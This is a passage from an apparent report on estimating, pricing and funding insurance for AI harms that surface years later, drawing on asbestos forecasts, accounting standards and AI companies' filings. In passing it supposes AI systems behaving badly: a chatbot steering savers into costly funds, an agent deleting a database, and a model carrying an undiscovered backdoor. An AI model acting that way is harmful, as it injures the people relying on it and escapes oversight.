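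A change in the mix of uses can distort the estimate as much. Suppose victims report 80% of customer-service claims in the first year but only 10% of medical ones. If the two used to produce equal numbers of claims, 45% of the total arrived in the first year, and the factor to ultimate is 2.22. If medical uses come to produce 80 of every 100 claims, only 24 will arrive in the first year, and the chain ladder will project a total of 53 instead of 100. Splitting the data by use solves this, but only if each part is large enough. Bornhuetter and Ferguson quote another actuary's comparison of statistics to a crumbly cake, which becomes "a useless collection of crumbs" if someone slices it in too many directions. An insurer that separated its AI claims by model version, industry and month would soon have no claims in most of its cells.

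A slower reporting pattern is especially easy to miss if it first appears in an old, small deployment year. In an example from Bornhuetter and Ferguson, an insurer growing by 30% a year sees $200,000 more in late claims from an old year than it expected. If it raises its reserve in line with that year's experience, the reserve comes to $1.95 million. But if the extra claims reflect a lasting delay in reporting, the newer, larger years will have the same delay, and the insurer needs $3.04 million.

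Publicity has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. If a newspaper story caused 30 of the 90 claims for 2026 to arrive early, those 30 add 286 to the chain ladder's estimate of ultimate claims, although the story harmed no one. If those 30 people would otherwise never have claimed, their claims do add to the total, but there is still no reason to expect the other 256. The insurer's best course is to ask new claimants what prompted them to come forward.

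A burst of discovery in an old year distorts the estimate more, because the last growth factor in the triangle depends entirely on the 2023 row. If a search of stored logs had found ten more victims from that year, its count would be 90, the factor would rise from 1.33 to 1.5, and the total IBNR for all years would increase by 187. The 2026 surge in reports of software flaws was such a burst. An actuary who included the surge unadjusted in the growth factors would predict a similar one for every later year, but removing it completely would mean assuming that AI bug-finding was a one-off, which seems unlikely.

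New law can affect either a calendar year or a deployment year. A court ruling that makes old claims easier to pursue affects every deployment year's row at once. The EU's new product liability rules generally don't apply to older products, so the earlier rows may be a poor guide to the 2027 row. In Friedland's example of a car insurer that went through a legal reform and changed how it handled claims, the chain ladder put IBNR at $65 million based on reported claims and $155 million based on payments. Friedland treats a gap like this as a reason to try other methods, and the Bornhuetter-Ferguson estimates ranged from $64 million to $105 million.

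Actuaries look for such breaks before they trust a result. One check compares growth along the latest diagonal, which covers the most recent calendar year, with growth at the same ages in earlier years. In the invented triangle, claims in their second year grew by a factor of 2.89 in 2026, against 3.00 and 3.10 before. Claims in their third year grew by a factor of 1.90, against 2.00. Both 2026 factors are the lowest for their age, which might mean that reporting has slowed. But this would happen by chance about one time in six, so the triangle is too small to tell.

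A better check, which Bornhuetter and Ferguson recommended to insurers, is to forecast the coming year's claims and compare the forecast with the number that arrive. For AI use in 2026, the chain ladder predicts 176 new claims during 2027, Cape Cod predicts 133, and Bornhuetter-Ferguson with a prior of 500 predicts 103. Barring another surge, the insurer would know within a year which estimate was closest. It would learn almost nothing about the tail from the 2026 row, because those deployments do not complete their fourth year until December 2029.

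## Estimating claims when there is no history

A company that began selling an AI tool last year may have no claims yet, and so no claims triangle to project from. It can still estimate the eventual cost by estimating how much injury the tool's use will cause and how many claims will follow. Actuaries have done this for asbestos, and their published forecasts show where such estimates go wrong.

### The asbestos model

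An exposure model multiplies four inputs:

expected cost = people exposed × disease rate by years since exposure × share who claim × cost per claim.

Actuaries repeat the calculation for each future year and add up the results. *Update from the UK Asbestos Working Party* describes the British version, which forecasts deaths from the cancer mesothelioma, uses them to estimate the number of claimants, and multiplies that number by an average cost per claimant.

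The disease rate determines when claims must be paid. In the model behind the first British forecasts, the risk of mesothelioma is roughly proportional to the number of years since exposure raised to a power *k*. If *k* is 2.6, the risk 40 years after exposure is about six times (2^2.6) the risk after 20 years. Suppose that 100,000 workers each have a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 after 20 years, half of those who fall ill make a claim, and each claim costs £100,000. Claims would then cost £0.5 million in year 20 and about £3 million in year 40, ignoring deaths from other causes.

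### The British forecasts

In 2004 a working party of the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries estimated that future asbestos claims would cost British employers' insurers £4 billion to £10 billion. It expected between 38,000 and 48,000 mesothelioma claims, depending on the value of the model parameter *k*. According to *UK Asbestos Working Party Update 2020*, insurers were soon receiving about twice as many mesothelioma claims as the middle forecast. The claims made from 2004 to 2008 cost £924 million, compared with a forecast of £396 million to £437 million.

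The number of deaths was close to the forecast, but the share of sufferers who claimed rose from 36% in 2003 to 56% in 2007. The working party had assumed that it would stay at about a third, but had warned that a rise would make the estimates too low. It later found that the share had risen because court cases had put compensation in the news, the internet had made information easier to find, and doctors were diagnosing more patients before they died, when they could still give a witness statement.

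In 2009 the working party raised its central estimate to £11.3 billion and assumed that the share would keep rising. The share fell instead, and the 2020 estimate was £4.9 billion.

| Reason for the change | 2004 to 2009 estimate | 2009 to 2020 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Claims expected in 2009–2019 no longer lie ahead | – | −£3.5 billion |
| Share of sufferers who claim | +£3.7 billion | −£1.4 billion |
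| Number of mesothelioma deaths | +£0.6 billion | −£0.6 billion |
| Average cost and inflation | +£0.1 billion | −£1.2 billion |
| Other, such as a longer forecast period | +£2.2 billion | +£0.4 billion |

Apart from the passage of time, the largest correction on both occasions was to the share of people who claim. The working party wrongly assumed first that this share would not change, and then that a recent rise would continue.

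A wrong disease rate could have caused an even larger error. In 2009 the working party compared five models of future deaths. With the other inputs unchanged, the estimated cost of mesothelioma claims ranged from £6.4 billion to £20.5 billion, depending on the model. The model the working party chose predicted total deaths over the next ten years fairly well.

### The American forecasts

American forecasters disagreed even on how many people had been exposed to asbestos. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Overview of Asbestos Claims Issues and Trends* (2007) cites a 1982 estimate of 27.5 million people with significant exposure in industries such as shipbuilding. Later estimates, which counted exposure in any job, exceeded 100 million.

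Estimates of what asbestos claims would cost American insurers rose for years. In 2001 the consultancy Tillinghast-Towers Perrin expected the claims to total $200 billion, with American insurers paying 30%, or $60 billion (Insurance Journal, *Tillinghast-Towers Perrin Estimates $200B Price Tag for U.S. Asbestos Claims*, 2001). Milliman's *Asbestos a moving target* gives an early estimate of $70 billion for American insurers. The rating agency AM Best then raised its own estimate three times (Altonji, *Asbestos and Pollution*, 2010; Insurance Journal, 2012; Insurance Journal, 2016), but left it unchanged in December 2025.

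| Date | AM Best's estimate of insurers' eventual asbestos losses |
|---|---|
| Before December 2009 | $65 billion |
| December 2009 | $75 billion |
| December 2012 | $85 billion |
| November 2016 | $100 billion |
| December 2025 | $100 billion |

Altonji attributed the 2009 increase to persistently high annual losses, a growing share of mesothelioma claims and the diminishing effect of legal reforms. In 2016 AM Best also cited new treatments, earlier diagnosis and changing legal tactics. The estimate has been stable since then, but Intelligent Insurer's *Asbestos losses hit five year high* reports that insurers' asbestos losses rose to $1.5 billion in 2024.

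Medical knowledge was little help in predicting most asbestos claims. From 1998 to 2002, about 90% of claims were for conditions other than cancer, and most of these claimants had no impairment. The American Academy of Actuaries explains that the number of these claims depended more on lawyers' advertising and mass X-ray screening than on the course of the disease. In one set of about 500 X-rays from asbestos lawsuits, doctors working for the claimants' lawyers had reported signs of asbestos disease in 96%. Independent radiologists who re-read the X-rays for a study found abnormalities in 4.5%.

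The list of defendants grew as well. When asbestos manufacturers went bankrupt, claimants turned to companies with a weaker connection to the material, including Campbell's Soup and the baby-food maker Gerber. By 2002 they had sued more than 8,400 companies. An insurer that forecast the disease perfectly could still have missed these claims because it had not considered a soup company an asbestos risk.

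### Which lessons carry over to AI

The share of victims who claim will probably be just as unstable for AI harms. Claims for Horizon compensation multiplied after a television drama and a simpler offer, and a well-publicised court victory over an AI company could have a similar effect. New defendants are also likely. If a start-up that sold a faulty tool has closed, its victims may sue the developer of the underlying model or the business that used the tool.

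Counting the people exposed should be easier for AI than it was for asbestos, because developers' servers can log every use, whereas nobody kept a list of everyone who breathed in asbestos. The count becomes less reliable when other companies build a model into their products, as manufacturers once built asbestos into boilers and brakes.

The disease rate is much harder to transfer. Asbestos stayed in use for decades, so researchers could follow people exposed to the same material, whereas developers replace AI models every few months. The British model also assumes that asbestos fibres never leave the lungs, but a doctor's lost skill may come back with practice.

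AI harms also lack a signature disease. Mesothelioma is so closely tied to asbestos that British actuaries could compare registered deaths with claims and see that a larger share of sufferers were claiming. If a doctor misses a cancer because relying on an AI tool has left them out of practice, the case looks like any other missed cancer, and no register records missed cancers. If claims over an AI tool doubled, an insurer might be unable to tell whether the tool was harming more people or a larger share of those harmed were claiming.

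### A cost estimate for missed adenomas

The same kind of model can estimate claims that arise when doctors lose skill at colonoscopy. All the inputs below are invented except the 6-point fall in detection, which comes from the Polish study. A later Norwegian trial found no lasting fall.

| Step | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies by doctors who normally use AI | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
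| Share done without AI | 5% | 50,000 |
| Fall in the detection rate | 6 percentage points | 3,000 patients with missed adenomas |
| Share who develop cancer as a result | 5% | 150 patients |
| Share of those who claim | 20% | 30 claims |
| Cost per claim | £500,000 | £15 million |

The estimate leaves out any cancers that the AI helps to prevent in the other 950,000 examinations.

The next table varies the share of patients who develop cancer and the share who claim.

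| Develop cancer as a result | 5% claim | 20% claim | 40% claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £0.75 million | £3 million | £6 million |
| 5% | £3.75 million | £15 million | £30 million |
| 10% | £7.5 million | £30 million | £60 million |

The highest figure is 80 times the lowest. For comparison, varying only the fall in detection across its 95% confidence interval (1.6 to 10.5 points) gives a range of £4 million to £26 million.

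The weakest input is the share of patients who develop cancer as a result, which the Polish study did not measure. It could be close to zero if doctors mainly missed small growths that would never become dangerous or that the next examination would catch in time. The share who claim is also a guess, but insurers can compare it with claim rates for other missed diagnoses.

### What "no claims yet" means

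As with software failures, an absence of claims sets only an upper limit on the claim rate. If 10,000 deployments have produced no claims and every claim would have surfaced by now, the 95% upper bound is about 3 in 10,000. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no claims would be below 5%.

Late claims weaken this evidence. If each of *n* deployments leads to an average of *p* claims, and a share *s* of claims surfaces by today, the probability of having seen none is approximately

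e^(−*n* × *p* × *s*).

Suppose each of *n* deployments has probability *p* of eventually producing a claim, and a share *s* of those claims would have surfaced by now. The chance of having seen no claims is 5% when *n* × *p* × *s* is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3 / (*n* × *s*). If only a tenth of claims would have surfaced by now, 10,000 deployments provide as much information as 1,000 fully observed ones, and the bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. At that rate, the 10,000 deployments would eventually produce about 30 claims.

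A company with no claims cannot estimate *s* from its own data, so it has to borrow a reporting pattern from another product or make an assumption about latency. The formula also treats the deployments as independent. If all 10,000 use the same model and the main danger is a hidden flaw in that model, they are closer to a single observation than to 10,000.

The upper bound is a cautious limit, not a best estimate. To get a best estimate, an insurer can combine the absence of claims with a starting estimate. For example, it might expect 1 claim per 1,000 deployments and give that judgment as much weight as 2 claims from 2,000 fully observed deployments. If a tenth of claims would have surfaced, the new estimate is

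(2 + 0) / (2,000 + 1,000) = 0.67 per 1,000.

If all of them would have surfaced, the estimate is 2 / 12,000, or 0.17 per 1,000. The same clean record therefore lowers the estimate by a third in one case and five-sixths in the other. The Bornhuetter-Ferguson method can then use the result as its prior.

### Comparable claims

Insurers can base a starting estimate on older kinds of insurance. Trout and colleagues argue that if a chatbot copies protected text or gives bad financial advice, the legal cost should be similar to that of an employee doing the same. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, suggests using cyber, media, professional and product liability claims to estimate the size of losses.

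This helps more in estimating the cost of a claim than the number of claims. An employee who misunderstands a rule may mislead a few dozen customers, while a chatbot can repeat the error to thousands before anyone notices.

Public data provide only a rough guide to frequency. Trout and colleagues report that an index of AI incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while an index of use grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They consider the data too noisy, and the period too short, for strong conclusions. The incident index also excludes unreported harm. The worst individual losses seem to be getting larger.

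Insurers can sometimes price a risk well with little data. According to Trout and colleagues, insurers priced nuclear accidents remarkably accurately by the 1970s with very little experience of them. But Trout and colleagues also estimate that a cycle of development, deployment and learning takes about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for AI agents, so AI insurers have much less time to correct a mistake.

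### Expert estimates and scenarios

Experts can estimate inputs that nobody has measured. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends diverse panels, training in judging probabilities, and formal procedures such as the Delphi method, in which experts usually revise their estimates after seeing the group's anonymous answers. It also recommends Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain input from a range of possible values and repeats the calculation many times.

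In the colonoscopy example, suppose experts give middle values of 5% for the cancer share and 20% for the claim share, and are 90% sure that each true value lies within a factor of three in either direction. If the two errors are independent and lognormal, a simulation would put 90% of results between about £3 million and £71 million. The average would be £23 million, well above the middle estimate of £15 million, because a few very expensive outcomes pull it up. An insurer that charged only enough to cover the middle estimate would lose money on average. The British working party similarly warns that its central asbestos scenario represents the most likely outcome, not the average.

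The simulation cannot correct an error that all the experts share. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from historical rates without AI, estimates how much AI adds, and has outside experts review the figures. As a check, the researchers gave one cybersecurity reviewer some falsified estimates, and the reviewer objected to three of them. That result is encouraging, but it comes from only one person, and noticing a wrong estimate is easier than producing an accurate one. Errors would also be harder to notice in estimates about skill loss or pension advice, where experts have seen few completed cases.

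Scenarios can reveal losses that are missing from the historical record. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes that one team write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes while insurance specialists estimate the probability and cost of each, and that the two groups take turns revising their work. In its mathematical model, this produces better estimates than history alone, under certain assumptions about the cost of writing and evaluating scenarios. The procedure may also restrain pessimism, because a frightening story can look less likely once someone has to estimate the probability of every step. For delayed harm, the writers should also specify when each event happens and when the victims find out, since those dates determine which insurance policy pays.

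### Watching the research for future lawsuits

Insurers can use scientific papers to anticipate lawsuits before any claims arrive, because claimants often need research to prove that a product causes an injury. An insurer could track whether studies of a suspected harm agree, whether they involve real patients, and whether they measure an injury a court would compensate.

On this test, colonoscopy would be worth watching but would not yet justify a large premium increase, because none of the Polish, Norwegian and Japanese studies showed that fading skill had led to additional cancers. A study showing this would matter much more to an insurer than another study of detection rates.

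Research is a poor way to detect some other harms early. For example, few scientists are likely to spend thirty years following people who took a chatbot's pension advice. Claims can also arrive in large numbers with weak medical evidence, as they did for asbestos, so an insurer should track lawyers' advertising and court decisions as well as research.

### Prices based on tests

AI systems can be tested before they cause a loss, and Trout and colleagues want insurers to use the results in place of missing claims data. Ordinary performance tests would show how often a system fails, and deliberate attacks on it would show how bad a failure could be. They propose this formula:

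premium = severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor / (1 − profit margin).

The system factor reflects the design and its safeguards. The accumulation factor adds a charge for losses that could hit many customers at once. In an invented example, an agent performs a million tasks a year and fails once in every 100,000, and each failure costs $20,000. The expected annual loss is $200,000. Multiplying it by factors of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.25 gives $450,000, and a profit margin of 10% of the premium brings the premium to $500,000.

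Test results have an advantage over past claims because they describe the current version of the customer's own system. Trout and colleagues note that the length of tasks agents can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months, so claims data soon become outdated. But an insurer should keep old test results, because if it receives a claim in 2031 over advice given in 2026, it will need to know how the 2026 version performed.

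The formula has no term for delay. Two products with the same failure rate would have the same premium even if claims about one arrived within a month and claims about the other took ten years, during which costs and laws could change.

### Prices based on logs

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting prices from logs of what agents do. The software sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment. It then scores the action on how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late it comes in the task and how clearly a loss could be traced to it. Irreversibility multiplies the rest of the score, so an action that only reads data is counted as adding no risk.

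The software combines these scores with the customer's circumstances to estimate the probability and size of a loss. The expected claim is

probability × traceability × insured share × average payment after the deductible and limit.

With a 2% probability, a traceability of 0.8, an insured share of 90% and a payment of $50,000, the expected claim is $720.

In a simulated group of customers, the average pricing error was $17,700 when everyone was charged the same price for the same product, and $569 with this method. However, the framework's own rules generated the simulated losses, so the small error mainly shows that the prices reproduce those rules, not that they match what real insurers would pay.

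Results on real logs were more modest. On 5,000 records of coding tasks, the risk score was higher for a failed task than for a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a separate analysis of 1,000 coding records, using the logs to decide when to intervene reduced the estimated average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. The loss estimates were scaled using 31 public cases.

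Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no completed insurance claims and that their figures are not final premium rates. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged. Xu and colleagues say this supports the labelling rules but not the dollar amounts, and they limit the method to agents with defined tasks and permissions.

Log-based pricing is best suited to sudden losses, such as an agent deleting a database. It could badly underestimate the cost of losses that build slowly. A system that reads a saver's records and recommends an expensive fund may take no action that looks irreversible, yet the saver could lose £51,800. The log of a colonoscopy system would record correctly marked growths but not the gradual decline in the doctor's own skill.

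### Do laboratory failures predict claims?

Zhu writes that safety tests by AI developers "do not constitute actuarial loss experience", although they can reveal how losses might happen. A claim arises only when a failure in real use injures someone who notices the injury and decides to sue. In the colonoscopy example, 3,000 missed diagnoses produce only 30 claims, or 1%. If that share rose to 3%, claims would triple without any change in the failure rate.

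Test conditions can also differ from real use. For example, people using AI models reached far worse medical conclusions than the models did alone. Rare failures are another problem, because a tester would need about 300,000 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000.

Test scores may be better at ranking customers than at predicting the number of claims. If two hospitals use similar tools for similar patients, the one whose tool fails more often in tests will probably have more claims, even if nobody knows how many. Insurers could check this by recording each customer's scores when a policy starts and comparing them with later claims, but for slow harms this would take years.

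Zhu advises insurers to record an AI-specific cause for every claim from the start. If they file early AI claims under general cyber or professional liability, they will have nothing to compare the test scores with.

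## Setting money aside for claims that have not arrived

An insurer with occurrence policies covering AI use in 2026 must record the expected cost of that year's unreported claims as a reserve, even if nobody has complained yet. The companies that build or use the AI usually record nothing. Their closest equivalent to a reserve is a provision, a liability of uncertain timing or amount, and most late AI harms don't meet the accounting tests for recording one.

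An insurer has promised by contract to pay for covered losses, so it mainly has to work out how much it will owe and when. A chatbot developer has usually made no such promise to its users, so it owes them money only if the law makes it liable.

Recording a provision lowers a company's reported profit but does not set cash aside, so the company can still spend the money. If the company then fails, its victims have to compete with its other creditors for payment. Future victims can count on payment only if someone estimates the cost of their claims well and holds the money where the company cannot spend it.

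### The accounting tests

Companies in most large economies outside the United States follow international accounting standards, and IAS 37 covers provisions. A company must record a provision if a past event has left it with an obligation, it will probably (more likely than not) have to pay, and it can estimate the amount reliably. If payment is possible but not probable, the company describes the risk in a note to the accounts. If the chance is remote, it can leave the risk out.

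The American standard, ASC 450, requires a company to record a loss that is probable and that it can reasonably estimate. Here "probable" means likely to occur, which accountants often read as a chance of about 75%.

Suppose a company might have to make a single payment of £100 million because of a past event. The table leaves out discounting and the insurer's margin for risk.

| Chance of having to pay | Insurer, international rules | Other company, IAS 37 | Other company, ASC 450 |
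|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | £30 million | Nothing (note only) | Nothing (note only) |
| 60% | £60 million | About £100 million | Probably nothing (note only) |
| 90% | £90 million | About £100 million | £100 million |

If ten companies each have a 30% chance of owing £100 million, they can expect to pay £300 million between them, but none records a liability.

The rules work better for large groups of similar claims. A manufacturer records the expected cost of repairs under guarantee, even though any one appliance will probably not need one. An AI company with years of claims data could treat unreported claims the same way, as NHS Resolution does.

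When the estimate is a range, the two standards can give very different figures. In the colonoscopy example, changing only the share of patients who develop cancer moved the cost from £3 million to £30 million. If the company had to record a liability and no figure in that range was more likely than another, it would record the midpoint of £16.5 million under IAS 37 but only £3 million under ASC 450.

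American companies may not even have to disclose a late harm if no potential claimant has shown awareness of a possible claim. In that case, they must disclose it only if a claim is probable and has a reasonable chance of succeeding. Victims of delayed harm are often unaware of it, so this exception could cover most of them.

| Late harm | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The company has agreed a settlement | Recorded | The amount and dates are known |
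| A log search finds faulty advice, but nobody has claimed | Note, or recorded if payment is probable | The company knows of the fault but not how many users will claim |
| Savers don't know that a chatbot put them in expensive funds | Probably nothing | The developer may not be liable, and no one has complained |
| Doctors' skills have faded, but no patient has been injured | Nothing | No injury has created an obligation |
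| A model contains an undiscovered backdoor | Nothing | The company does not know about it |

A company that searches its old logs may find a liability it has to record, and so report a lower profit than a competitor that never looks. Auditors can ask what a company knows about past faults, but they are unlikely to find a harm the company has not noticed.

### What AI companies have disclosed

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, as a step towards selling shares to the public. In it, the company warns that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that the company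 also says its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

Issuing such warnings does not set any money aside. Companies write them broadly because investors may sue over a risk that was left out, so the warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic expects to pay. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports a more concrete disclosure, that Anthropic has given some indemnities, or promises to cover someone else's losses, without a cap. Depending on their terms, Anthropic could have to pay for a late claim against a customer years after the sale.

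Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors is the kind of liability that accounting handles well, because the claimants, amounts and dates are all known. EconoFact calls it the largest copyright settlement in history, and Sellers reports that insurance did not pay all of it. Anthropic paid a $450 million instalment in August 2026 and owes the next by September 2027, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

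SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026, carries less insurance than many companies and sometimes none, and uses its own funds to cover losses from cyberattacks and system failures, according to its *S-1/A*, a draft prospectus. In August it reported that it had set aside more than $350 million for probable litigation costs, according to *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026). Its disputes include cases over sexualised fake images from its Grok chatbot and some involving the social network X, so the money is probably not all for AI, and none of it is for harms that nobody has noticed.

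In October 2025, OpenAI had only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks and was considering paying some claims from investors' money, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. The coverage figure is disputed, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), but even if correct, it is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in one case. OpenAI had also considered setting up its own insurance company, Asianet Newsable reports. By June 2026, OpenAI had confidentially submitted a prospectus, according to AllMind.

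None of these reports describes money set aside for AI claims that nobody has made yet. The largest developers could pay large claims today. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, but its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If revenue fell sharply, people harmed by an old model could have to compete with the company's suppliers for whatever money was left.

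### What a distant promise is worth

Suppose a company will owe £100 million in 15 years. At 4% interest, the amount it needs today is

100 / 1.04¹⁵ = £56 million.

If it sets nothing aside and has a 3% chance of failing each year, the probability that it will still exist to pay is

0.97¹⁵ = 63%.

A company with a 10% yearly chance of failure, which is plausible for a start-up, has only a 21% chance of surviving 15 years. If it fails, it may leave some assets for its creditors, but a software firm's main assets are often its staff and its models, which can lose their value quickly.

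The £56 million is enough only if the company will eventually pay £100 million in total. If the £100 million is in today's prices and the cost of claims rises by 2% a year, the company needs about £75 million now. If costs rise as fast as the investments grow, it needs the full £100 million now.

Paying in gradually is easier for the company but leaves too little in the fund during the early years. A payment of £5 million at the end of each year would build up to £100 million by year 15. If the company failed after five payments, the fund would hold £27 million. If left invested, this would grow to £40 million by year 15, leaving the victims £60 million short.

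### Why a firm that may fail takes too little care

In 1986, the economist Steven Shavell called the effect of insolvency on safety the "judgment proof problem". Suppose a firm with £10 million of assets has a 2% chance of causing £100 million of harm. A £400,000 safety measure that halved that chance would prevent an expected £1 million of harm, so it would be worth buying. But the firm can lose at most £10 million, so the measure would save it only £100,000 on average, and the firm would have no financial reason to buy it.

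Delay extends the problem to firms that are rich today. Suppose a firm could easily pay £100 million now, but the claims will arrive in 15 years and the firm has a 3% chance of failing each year. In today's money, the safety measure prevents £560,000 of expected harm, which still justifies its cost. But the firm will pay claims only if it survives, and it has a 63% chance of doing so. The measure therefore saves the firm only £350,000 in expected claims, which is less than the measure costs, so the firm doesn't buy it. Managers may care even less if they expect to have left by then.

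Firms can also arrange to have few assets when claims arrive. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by about 20%. Two later studies used changes in the law to make better comparisons.

Akey and Appel (2021) examined a 1998 ruling in which the US Supreme Court gave parent companies more protection from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because the companies invested less in pollution control. Boomhower (2019) studied the opposite change in Texas, which began requiring oil and gas producers to post a bond or similar security. Small producers cut their output and improved their environmental records, and much of the production moved to larger firms with better records.

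Both studies concern pollution, where regulators can measure at least some of the damage. An AI firm that sheds its liabilities may be harder to catch, because software is easy to transfer. A start-up can move its staff and code to a larger company through a sale and leave its old customers with claims against an empty shell company, although courts sometimes hold the buyer responsible.

Large companies have tried this too. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson moved claims that its talc caused cancer into a new subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. A federal appeals court ordered the bankruptcy case dismissed in 2023 because the subsidiary was not in financial distress. Judges rejected two further bankruptcy attempts.

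### Ways to hold the money

Other industries with long-delayed costs have used several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who pays | When | If the estimate is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captive insurer | The company, through its own insurance subsidiary | Before claims | The company adds money, or victims go short |
| Compulsory insurance | The company, through premiums | Before claims | The insurer pays up to the limit |
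| Surety bond | A bank or insurer, which then seeks repayment from the company | When the company fails to pay | Victims get no more than the fixed amount |
| Industry levy | The firms in business when it is charged | Before or after claims | The levy rises, or payments fall |
| Asbestos trust | A bankrupt manufacturer, and often its insurers | After bankruptcy | Every victim receives a smaller share |
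| Nuclear decommissioning fund | The plant's operator | During the plant's life | The operator adds money if it can |
| US nuclear liability pool | All reactor operators | Mostly after an accident | Congress decides what to do |

A company can set money aside for future claims in a captive, an insurer that it owns. As an insurer, the captive has to estimate unreported claims, and a regulator can limit how much the parent takes out. But it does not spread the risk, since the parent's money still pays for the parent's losses. Some captives also lend their assets back to the parent, so the money may not be available if the parent fails. Naik (2026) reports in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* that data centres are driving demand for captives to cover physical risks, which is not evidence that developers are saving for claims by their users.

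Compulsory insurance deals with Shavell's problem if the insurer can see how careful the firm is and charge accordingly. If it can't, the firm has even less reason to take care than it had without insurance. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommends compulsory cover for certain uses of AI. For delayed harm, the law would also have to specify the type of policy, because a firm could comply by buying a claims-made policy each year, then close and leave its later victims with nothing.

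Asbestos trusts show the risk of setting money aside too late. The trust for victims of Johns-Manville began by paying claims in full in 1988 and soon ran short. From 1995 it paid 10% of a claim's value, and it later cut this to about 5%. Early claimants therefore received much more than people who developed the same disease later. An AI compensation fund could avoid this by paying everyone a conservative share of their claim at first and adding more once the total number of claims was known, although victims would have to wait for full payment.

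A nuclear decommissioning fund is better protected because the operator pays into an outside trust while the plant is still earning money. American regulators check the balance regularly and can require the operator to add to it. This would be a good model for AI if anyone could estimate the cost of future claims as well as engineers can estimate the cost of dismantling a reactor.

Since 2014, insurers that now sell employers' liability cover in Britain have paid a levy to compensate some people with mesothelioma who can trace neither their old employer nor its insurer. The levy raises money as claims arrive, so nobody has to forecast them decades ahead. But insurers pay for asbestos exposure that others may have covered, so the levy does little to encourage care. An AI levy would also fall on companies still in business, including developers that had been careful.

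### The nuclear pool as a model

Each American nuclear site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments of at most about $25 million. With around 95 reactors, this makes roughly $16 billion available, most of which no one has to set aside in advance.

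A shared pool gives reactor operators a reason to watch one another, since each pays for the others' accidents, but it depends on the operators still being in business when claims arrive. Reactors are licensed, hard to move and expected to run for decades, while an AI developer could merge or close within a few years. If five developers each promised £2 billion and each had a 3% yearly chance of failing, a pool that called in the money after 15 years would collect, on average, £6.3 billion of the £10 billion promised.

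The actual shortfall could be larger, because the developers' failures would not be independent. A scandal that produced huge claims against one developer might scare away customers from all five, just when the pool needed the developers' money. An AI pool should therefore hold more cash in advance than the nuclear pool does, and make departing members pay for their past exposure.

### A mutual owned by developers

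In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani, Trout and Kvist (2026) propose a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, for the leading AI developers. It would enforce safety standards, pool safety research and have members review one another's incidents. They argue that lawsuits alone are not enough, because courts are slow and most cases end in settlements instead of expert investigations.

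For delayed harm, the main advantage of a mutual insurer is that somebody would have to estimate unreported claims. The mutual could ask its members for exposure data and old test results that they would not give an outside insurer. If a member closed, the mutual would still hold the premiums that member had paid.

Sharing losses can also weaken each member's incentive to prevent them. If five equal members split every loss, a developer that causes £100 million of harm pays only £20 million. The other four pay the remaining £80 million, so they have a strong reason to inspect its work. The mutual will improve safety only if those inspections work and it can charge a careless member more or expel it. Competitors may be reluctant to open their systems to one another. They might also agree on standards that suit them all, so a regulator would need to see the inspection results.

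Five members are also very few for an insurer. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers cannot afford a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk", Asianet Newsable reports. A mutual made up only of the developers would still carry that risk, because if the same kind of fault affected all their models, every member would claim at once and the pool would have no other members to cover the losses.

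### Catastrophe bonds and state backstops

Trout and colleagues think private AI insurance with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. For catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack or the collapse of critical infrastructure, they suggest the mutual may need support from catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops.

Investors who buy a catastrophe bond put their money in a trust and earn interest. If a defined disaster occurs before the bond matures, usually within about three years, the insurer keeps some or all of the money. Because the cash is already in the trust, payment does not depend on the developer's survival. The bonds suit sudden events with a clear date and are a poor match for slow harm. They would not pay out if pupils failed to learn to write over ten years, and a three-year bond sold in 2027 would mature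 before a backdoor planted that year was used in 2032. Investors also want a credible estimate of the probability, which nobody can yet give for most AI disasters.

With a state backstop, the government pays losses above a certain level. The United States set one up for terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when insurers began to exclude terrorism. The government can later recover some of its spending through a surcharge on policies. A backstop is attractive for delayed harm because a state is much more likely than a start-up to exist in 15 years.

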